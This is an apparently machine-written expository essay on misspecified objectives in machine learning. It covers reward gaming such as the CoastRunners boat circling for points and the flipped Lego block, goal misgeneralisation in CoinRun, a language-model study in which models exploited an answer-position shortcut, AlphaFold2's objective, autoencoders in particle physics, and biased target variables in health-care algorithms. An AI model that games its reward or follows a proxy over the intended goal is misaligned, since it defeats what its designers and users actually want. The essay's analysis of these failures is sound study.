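# Problem framing and misspecified objectives in learned systems that act

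## The parts of a learning problem and the ways its objective can be wrong

In machine learning, problem framing means turning something people want into a task that a computer can learn. Someone chooses the data, decides what the system should predict or which outcomes to reward, and picks a formula that scores the system's performance. Training then adjusts the system, usually in many small steps, to improve this score, which is called the *objective*. The *true objective* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. An objective is *misspecified* if it differs from the true objective.

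A system's training objective usually differs somewhat from what its designers want. Designers can rarely express what they want in mathematics, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes its place. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives two examples of proxies that have worked well. Designers want an image classifier to label any image correctly, but they train it to make few mistakes on one particular collection of labelled images. They want a language model to give sensible answers to any text, but they train it to predict the next word.

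### Fitting a model to data

In the simplest kind of learning problem the designer settles five things. The data are a list of $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$. The target $y_i$ is the answer the system should give for that input. The set of possible models, $\mathcal{F}$, contains every rule for getting from inputs to answers that training could end up with; for a neural network of a given design, each setting of its adjustable numbers is one member of the set. The loss, $\ell$, measures how bad it is to answer $f(x)$ when the target is $y$. Finally there is a test of success, which comes after training. Training itself uses the first four, and looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

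$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a smart speaker that activates when somebody says its name, $x$ is a snippet of sound, $y$ is whether somebody said "Alexa" in it, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues explain in *Dive into Deep Learning* that nobody knows how to write a program by hand that detects the word. But people recognise it easily, so they can label many recordings.

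A model is usually tested on examples held back from training and picked at random from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares passing this test to a contract that covers the model's average performance on future data from that source, but not on data from anywhere else.

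### Choosing actions

An *agent* is a system that acts, and its designer has a different form to fill in. At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A *reward* function $R$ gives a number for what happened. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes this as maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards:

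$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The sum is the *discounted return*, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps counts as about 8.2.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The state is the situation in the level, the actions are the player's moves, and the reward is 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else.

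The reward function is the obvious place for a mistake, but other parts of the task specification can also be wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards the designer adds to help learning. A simulator with a bug is therefore a faulty specification too. For example, one simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

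### The boat race

The best-known case of a faulty reward comes from the game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). Most players take the goal to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

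OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game for an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems, and used the game's score as the reward. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. The agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

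The learning algorithm worked, in that it found a policy with a very high total reward, but none of that reward depended on finishing the course. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the case to *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it doesn't have to find the goal by luck. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the reward for each step is the change in some fixed measure of progress. The targets gave the boat points again each time it circled. If it had instead gained points for moving forward along the course and lost them for moving back, a full circle would have earned it no net points (leaving discounting aside).

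Clark and Amodei made the general point that designers use proxies that are easy to measure because it is often hard or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do. These proxies often do no harm. Economists have a related maxim, Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it.

### Misspecification, misgeneralisation, underspecification

The boat went wrong because its designers wrote down the wrong objective, but a learned system can also go wrong when the objective is right. Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, such as a robot moving a mug across a room promptly without breaking anything. The *design specification* is the formula that goes into the system, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to other objects. The *revealed specification*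 is what the system actually does.

Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and the design. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped the red block upside down where it lay, which raised the bottom face and collected the reward. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out such conditions beforehand, even though they are easy to state afterwards.

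In *misgeneralisation*, the reward function is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards during training, and the agent had learned to go right. The reward function correctly gave it a low score in the test levels.

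Langosco and colleagues call the reward $R$ the intended objective, and say that a policy misgeneralises when it continues to act capably in a new environment but earns little of $R$ and appears to optimise some other reward $R'$. This requires a training environment varied enough for the policy to learn real skill, and a proxy that correlates with $R$ in training but not later. Neither condition is rare, but together they do not make the failure inevitable. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

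Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary breakdown because the agent still acts skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, though it would have scored about zero by standing still.

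Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so every reward in training was correct. After training, they shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94% of the questions. Some models could still do the mathematics. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer but then selected a wrong option on 66% of the test questions according to an AI judge, or 19% according to a simple check on the final number. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut under the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine whether a system will misgeneralise.

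Misgeneralisation may arise partly because training maximises an average. If situations that would reveal a wrong goal are rare, a policy can handle them badly and still come close to the best possible average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when it minimises the largest expected *regret* in any one environment. Regret is the shortfall from the best return achievable in that environment. In the paper's experiments, existing methods of training for low regret were more robust, but did not always find the policies that minimise the largest regret.

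*Underspecification* is a property of the whole set-up, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong. D'Amour and colleagues call a learning process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on the held-out test. Those models may behave quite differently elsewhere, and the process has no way to distinguish them. The simplest example in their paper is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days fits the data as well as $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulations,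 the forecast depended on the arbitrary value from which the fitting procedure started.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, their accuracies were near 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to which models would do well on the pixelated ones. Larger models may vary less in some ways. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds became similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never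 did. This agreement in word predictions does not rule out differences in behaviour on unusual inputs.

All three failures can occur in one system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that are always true. The labels fit two rules equally well, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the human engineer would say", so the task is underspecified. An agent that learns the second rule will misgeneralise when it is given code written to fool the engineer. If the training data had included such code and the engineer had labelled it wrongly, the objective would also be misspecified, and training would favour the second rule over the first.

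One can often tell the cases apart by checking how the bad behaviour scores under the written objective. The boat's circling scored very well, so the fault was in the objective, whereas the CoinRun agent scored nothing for running past the coin. Training again with a different seed and comparing the results on something other than the usual test can reveal underspecification.

Writers use these terms differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified, and classes misgeneralisation as a problem of underspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecification. It also calls misspecification a failure of "outer alignment" and relates misgeneralisation to "inner misalignment". The *International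 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates misspecification from misgeneralisation, and still uses the coin example to illustrate misgeneralisation. Researchers have also begun to ask whether they can predict what a system will pursue from how it was trained. To study this, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

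### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the worry about objectives in the journal *Science* in May 1960, long before the boat example. By then, programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took this as evidence that machines can escape the effective control of their makers without being more intelligent than them. A machine can do this by acting so fast that its makers understand what it is doing only after it has done it.

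One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Since nobody could train it on real wars, it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene after a machine has started, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

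Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has turned the warning into a criticism of the field's basic method. In what he calls the standard model, people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Other fields take the same approach. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise utility or welfare. Russell argues that the standard model works in artificial settings such as Go, where the objective is easy to state in full, but that people have very little chance of stating their real-world objectives completely and correctly. A more capable machine then pursues the faulty objective more effectively. Russell proposes that machines remain uncertain about what the true objective is.

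Both arguments assume that the machine pursues the purpose people gave it. The CoinRun agent did not, so a designer who managed to meet Wiener's condition and write exactly the right reward would still have to check what the trained system had learned to pursue.

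## Learned models used as scientific instruments

Many learned systems take no actions. Scientists use some of them as instruments, giving them inputs and interpreting the outputs. The objective still matters because it determines what the model learns to compute, which may not be what the scientist needs to know. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a major success of machine learning in science, but it left much of the protein-folding problem open. In particle physics, a method for finding unusual collisions did well in tests partly for the wrong reason.

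### What AlphaFold2's training rewarded

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, divide the folding problem into three questions. Which physical forces make a protein's natural shape the stable one? How does the chain reach that shape so quickly, when even 100 amino acids have at least $3^{200}$ possible arrangements? Can the final shape be computed from the sequence alone? The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also distinguishes predicting the final structure from explaining the folding process.

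*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and an alignment of the sequences of related proteins, sometimes with known structures of relatives as well. The alignment helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together as proteins evolve. The network outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens, and it is trained by comparing these positions with experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

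The main part of the loss is the *frame-aligned point error*. The training program lays the predicted structure over the true one many times, lining up a different small piece of the protein each time, and measures how far every atom is from its correct place. If $d_{ki}$ is the distance for atom $i$ when piece $k$ is lined up, the error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_{ki},\, c)$$

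where the cap $c$ limits how much any badly misplaced atom can add. Smaller terms in the loss reward the network for such things as filling in hidden parts of the alignment and estimating its own accuracy, and late in training another term penalises impossible geometry. No term rewards getting the forces right, or the shapes a chain passes through while it folds. A network that found the final structures by any method at all could score just as well.

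In CASP14, a 2020 blind contest for predicting protein structures, AlphaFold2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

The training data also affect what a prediction means. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold generally produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Human haemoglobin, for example, consists of four chains and depends on iron-containing haem groups for its structure. Balasco and colleagues found that AlphaFold gives each chain the shape it has in the complete molecule, even when predicting that chain alone. This prediction is useful to a biologist who wants to know the chain's shape in the blood, but misleading to one who wants to know whether the chain would hold that shape by itself. Balasco and colleagues argue that ignoring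 thermodynamics has contributed to AlphaFold's success.

### Whether it learned some physics anyway

AlphaFold2 may have learned some physics without any direct reward for it, because telling stable shapes from unstable ones would improve its predictions. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested this by withholding the alignment and giving the network a candidate structure, or decoy, as a hint. They scored thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins, multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence measures by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's own output. The rank correlation between this score and the decoy's true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a leading network for judging protein models, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the Rosetta software.

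AlphaFold predicted the same proteins poorly when it had neither an alignment nor a decoy. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that it has learned an energy function that lets it recognise a good structure, but that it needs evolutionary information to find one. They use "energy" to mean a score that is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a protein is to take a given shape, not a literal free energy.

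There is less evidence that AlphaFold2 has learned how proteins reach their final shapes. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared experimental data on folding with the intermediate structures that eight predictors, including AlphaFold2, generate before their final prediction. The intermediate structures carried some information about real folding pathways, but predicted those pathways less well than a trivial classifier based on features such as chain length.

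Mehta (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*. Mehta shrank and slightly blurred the network's weights in more and more of its layers. As the changes spread, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, lost its internal contacts in the order known from experiments, whereas random changes of the same size destroyed the structure. But the method did not recover the second natural fold of KaiB, a protein that switches between two shapes, in any of five trained versions of AlphaFold2.

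Mutations are a harder test. Balasco and colleagues gave AlphaFold a protein with up to eight mutations at once, each of which can destroy the structure in experiments, and it still predicted something close to the natural shape. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, ran a larger test on the newer AlphaFold 3, replacing amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 40% of the sequence changed, the predictions for single-chain proteins still kept the same overall fold on average. Nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown, but it is very unlikely that so many would have kept their fold. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* reports similar behaviour in models that predict how small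 molecules bind to proteins. These models were still prone to put the molecule in a binding site after mutations had made the site clearly unfavourable.

These results are compatible with AlphaFold having learned a limited energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov varied the shape while keeping a natural sequence, whereas Feldman and colleagues varied the sequence. The training structures come almost entirely from stable natural proteins, so the network had few examples from which to learn what a ruined sequence does. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reaches a similar view from work on protein binding. It suggests that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but one that is unlikely to resemble nature's except near its minima, where shapes are stable.

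### Looking for unknown particles with autoencoders

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider would like to find new particles without deciding beforehand what they look like. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (Farina, Nakai and Shih, 2018) proposed using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. If the network is trained only on ordinary collisions, it should rebuild unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error would mark a collision as worth a closer look.

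Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, tested the idea on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles. Each image had 1,600 pixels, and the autoencoder had to compress it into 32 numbers. Its loss was the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{1600}\sum_{j=1}^{1600}(x_j - \hat x_j)^2$$

where $x_j$ is the true brightness of pixel $j$ and $\hat x_j$ the rebuilt brightness. They trained it on jets from light quarks and gluons, known as QCD jets, and treated jets from top quarks as the anomalies. It did well. A randomly chosen top jet had a larger error than a randomly chosen QCD jet about 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

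When the two kinds of jet were swapped, an autoencoder trained on top jets should have reconstructed the unfamiliar QCD jets poorly, but its score fell to 36.5%, worse than guessing. It still tended to reconstruct QCD jets better than top jets, although there were none in its training data. Top jets are harder to reconstruct because they usually have three prongs and more non-zero pixels. The reconstruction error depended more on how complicated an image was than on how unfamiliar it was, and in the original test the unfamiliar top jets were also the more complicated images.

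Squared error made this worse. Suppose an autoencoder leaves two pixels black when their true brightnesses are 1.0 and 0.1. The bright pixel adds $1.0^2 = 1.0$ to the sum of squared errors, while the dim one adds only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Training therefore concentrated on the bright pixels. In one example image, after about 100 passes through the data, the autoencoder rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well but still failed to rebuild most of the others. The dim pixels by then accounted for most of the remaining error, but training got stuck, probably because improving them would have made the bright ones worse.

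Finke and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling the brightness. Taking the fourth root leaves 1.0 unchanged and raises 0.1 to about 0.56, so missing the dim pixel gives a squared error of about 0.32. They also tried a loss that smears each pixel over its neighbours, because ordinary squared error heavily penalises an image that is correct but shifted by one pixel.

| Brightness and loss | Trained on QCD jets, looking for top jets | Trained on top jets, looking for QCD jets |
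|---|---|---|
| Original, squared error | 91.2% | 36.5% |
| Square root, squared error | 91.9% | 56.6% |
| Fourth root, squared error | 74.4% | 68.6% |
| All non-zero pixels equal, squared error | 40.4% | 70.4% |
| Original, smeared loss | 92.8% | 48.6% |

With the fourth root, the method works in both directions but loses much of its ability to find top jets. Even the gains in the right-hand column are less than they seem, because none of the autoencoders trained with squared error found QCD jets better than a rule that picks images with few non-zero pixels.

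A more accurate autoencoder would not necessarily be better at finding anomalies. One that reconstructed every image perfectly would have zero loss but be useless, because it would reconstruct the anomalies perfectly too. Reconstruction error is a proxy for strangeness only while the autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and others badly, and the loss rewards only good reconstruction.

### Conscious and inadvertent misalignment

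In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher Boge uses both cases to extend Russell's worry about objectives to science. Boge starts from the idea that scientists value truth, knowledge and understanding for their own sake, and value things like predictive accuracy because they help to reach those aims. Which aim comes first depends on the research. At Boge's level one, researchers knowingly give a system an objective that serves, for example, accuracy when their ultimate aim is understanding. At level two, they unknowingly give it an objective that fails to serve their aim. Boge puts AlphaFold2 at level one and the autoencoders at level two, and argues that only level two should truly worry us.

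AlphaFold2 can be defended on three grounds. It has produced valuable knowledge of protein structures, even if the field also wanted to understand the folding mechanism. Prediction is a legitimate research problem of its own, and AlphaFold2's objective suits it. Roney and Ovchinnikov's work also suggests that the network has learned information relevant to the mechanism, which somebody might one day extract. The mutation results weaken this third defense, since an energy function that is reliable only near natural proteins is a poor guide to the forces in general, but the other two still hold. Jumper and colleagues said explicitly that they were solving the prediction part of the folding problem, so it is doubtful whether their objective was misaligned with their own aim.

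The problem with Boge's claim is that a misalignment is conscious only for the people who know about it. Balasco and colleagues cite the developers' figure of 2 million researchers who have used AlphaFold. A biologist who uses it to find out whether a mutation will destabilize a protein is asking about forces, but will get a confident prediction of an intact structure. If the biologist doesn't know how AlphaFold was trained, the misalignment is inadvertent, even if its designers understood it. Boge is right that a false belief about what a model delivers does more harm than a known limitation. But a known limitation can become a false belief as a tool spreads, so level one deserves some concern too.

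### How scientists catch these errors, and where the checks fail

The best check on a model's predictions is an experiment whose result could not have influenced the model. The organisers of CASP use recently solved protein structures that are not yet public, so the entrants can't have trained on the answers. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 on structures released after its training data ended. Across 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

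Such a test checks a model only on the question it was designed for. CASP could not reveal that AlphaFold ignores highly damaging mutations, because that requires testing whether predictions change when they should. Feldman and colleagues make the same point about standard held-out benchmarks. For some questions, there is little experimental data to test against. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* notes the lack of experimental structures for the intermediate stages of folding, which makes it hard to check a model's account of the folding pathway.

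Scale also limits how many predictions can be checked against experiment. By Balasco and colleagues' count, experimenters took nearly sixty years to determine about 200,000 protein structures, while AlphaFold's public database holds about 200 million predictions. Even if each experimental structure were used to check a different prediction, only about 0.1% of the predictions would be checked.

For the rest, users depend heavily on the model's own confidence. This confidence is informative, since Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between AlphaFold2's confidence and its accuracy across 10,795 chains. It is much less useful for choosing among several predictions for the same protein. When Feldman and colleagues had each system make five predictions per protein, the one with the highest confidence was the best at most 35% of the time for AlphaFold2 and about 25% for AlphaFold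 3, compared with 20% for picking at random. When it wasn't the best, it was usually only slightly less accurate than the best, but in a few cases it was much less accurate. AlphaFold 3 was also more confident about proteins that resembled a structure available before its training cutoff, so its confidence partly reflects how familiar a protein is.

Swapping the normal and anomalous data is an easy check, and Finke and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for autoencoders. It can expose a bias, but passing it doesn't prove that a method will find new physics, because the search is for something nobody has thought of and no test set contains. The fourth-root version passed largely because the relationship between its errors and the number of pixels had reversed.

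Scientists also often have time to check a model's output before acting on it. The swap test came more than two and a half years after Farina, Nakai and Shih's paper, and the physicists could find the fault on simulated jets before relying on the method for a discovery. A system that acts may do damage before anyone examines its output, and proposals to build AI that only predicts aim to preserve some of this time for checking.

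The delay shrinks when other software uses a prediction directly. Some protein-design programs repeatedly adjust a sequence to improve the structure that an AlphaFold-type model predicts for it. Feldman and colleagues argue that if the predicted structure barely responds to the sequence, the programs have no meaningful signal to guide those adjustments. They cite recent work in which designs with high confidence scores failed in the laboratory at appreciable rates. Laboratory tests still catch these errors, but only after somebody has made the protein.

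## Predictions that guide human decisions: choosing the target

Hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use predictive models to score people, then decide whom to treat, hire or investigate. A person usually makes the decision, but the score influences it, so it matters what the score predicts. The recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to predict is called its *target variable*.

### From an aim to a target variable

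Suppose an employer wants to hire good salespeople. The company has no direct record of who is "good", so someone has to choose a recorded measure to stand in for it. Passi and Barocas (2019) work through this example in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. The employer might want personable applicants, but that quality is hard to define and even harder to measure, whereas the company already tracks sales. The employer therefore defines a "good" employee as the person with the highest predicted sales, which turns hiring into a problem of predicting sales figures.

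The choice of target can change who gets the job. Sales may differ between groups of applicants, or the available data may predict sales better for one group than for another. The records may also be less accurate for some groups, which is harder to detect. Arrest records, for example, are a racially biased measure of crime. A model trained to predict arrests will reproduce the bias and still do well on held-out data, because those data contain the same bias.

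Passi and Barocas studied how companies make such choices, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including its project on special financing for car loans. They found that people kept negotiating the problem, whereas practical guides tend to put problem formulation at the start of a project, when managers explain what they want and analysts turn it into a prediction task. People rarely considered ethics explicitly during these negotiations. The available data and methods shaped the question as much as the company's goals did.

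Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Their interviewees had to predict things like the "authenticity" of a student's writing, usually from data that somebody had collected for another purpose. They judged a possible target by five criteria:

- validity, or whether it captures the thing they care about
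- simplicity
- how well a model can predict it
- whether it will work in other places
- the resources it requires

If a target failed on one criterion, interviewees might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one target. The car-loan team also swapped targets when the data for its first choice turned out to be unavailable. Some interviewees gave up on a project when no target was good enough.

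Validity is therefore only one of several considerations, and a target that is easy to predict is attractive because it makes the model look accurate. The data scientists often acknowledged that their targets were imperfect, and Guerdan and colleagues argue that improvising with the data sometimes produced good solutions that nobody would have planned. But the data scientists had little help choosing a target, because most software made for them becomes useful only after that choice.

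Training in machine learning doesn't make the choice easy either. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) report a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, teams picked a domain and described its prediction task. Some members of the organ transplant team described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, others as predicting who *would* receive one at a given hospital. Hospital records can supply the answers for the second task, but a model trained on them will repeat the hospital's past decisions, whether or not they were right.

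### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to offer a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

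Ideally, an algorithm would find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but its effect on each person is difficult to estimate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) explains that health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developers of one widely used algorithm then used the future cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need.

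Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to this algorithm, including its inputs, objective and predictions. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with a score above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The test was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy. If $R$ is the score and $H$ is a measure of health, an unbiased score would satisfy

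$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. By some measures of accuracy, cost still looked like a good proxy for health.

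To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer programme. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new target combined predictions of cost with predictions of the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth puts the reduction in bias at 86%, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Either figure is large for a change of target, but it partly reflects how the researchers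 measured bias. They counted the extra chronic conditions of Black patients at a given score, and the new target included chronic conditions. The new algorithm still relied on the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most.

### Decision dependence

A target can mislead even when the records measure the right outcome accurately. People's outcomes depend partly on the help they received, so the records do not show what would have happened without it. This effect of past decisions on the data is called *decision dependence*. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives the example of a child-welfare hotline. Its workers need to know how much danger a child will be in if they do not investigate, but their records include many children whose families were investigated and given services, which may have made those children safer.

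Let $X$ be what the agency knows about a person, and let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, such as whether somebody reports concerns about the child again. Let $T$ be 1 if the agency intervened and 0 if it didn't. Finally, let $Y(0)$ be the outcome the person would have had without intervention, and $Y(1)$ the outcome with it. The agency only ever observes one of these two for each person. An ordinary model trained on all the records learns

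$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$$

which is the average outcome under the agency's past mix of decisions. The decision requires

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$$

which is the expected outcome without intervention.

Consider a group of 1,000 similar people who each have a 50% risk of a bad outcome without help and a 10% risk with it. In the past the agency helped 800 of them, of whom 80 had a bad outcome. Of the 200 it didn't help, 100 had a bad outcome. The recorded risk is therefore 180 out of 1,000, or 18%:

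$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.18$$

Suppose a second group never received the agency's help and has a recorded risk of 25%. A model trained on these records would rank the second group as higher risk. If the agency followed the ranking and moved its help to the second group, the first group's risk would rise to 50%.

The size of the error follows a simple rule. Provided that people with the same $X$ were equally at risk whether or not they received help, the model understates the risk by

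$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \Pr(T=1 \mid X)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X]\big)$$

The error equals the share of people who received help multiplied by how much the help reduced their risk. In the example it is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, the difference between 50% and 18%. It is particularly harmful because it is largest for people who often received help and benefited greatly from it. More data will not reduce the error, and a held-out test will not reveal it, because 18% is the correct answer for records produced by the same past decisions.

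In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk. Doctors knew that these patients were in particular danger and gave them more intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have deprived patients with asthma of the care that had lowered their risk.

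### Repairing the target, and what the repair assumes

The simplest fix is to train the model only on people who received no intervention. In the example, 100 of these 200 people had a bad outcome, which gives the correct risk of 50%. Another method is to train on everyone, include $T$ as an input, and set $T$ to 0 when making predictions.

A third method reweights the data. Each untreated person counts as $1/p_0(X)$ people, where $p_0(X)$ is the probability that somebody with characteristics $X$ receives no intervention, and each treated person counts as zero. Here $p_0$ is 0.2, so each unhelped person counts as five. The 100 bad outcomes become 500 out of 1,000, which again gives 50%. Zhang and Coston write the two main versions of the repair as

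$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=0] = \mathbb{E}[wY \mid X], \qquad w = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{T=0\}}{p_0(X)}$$

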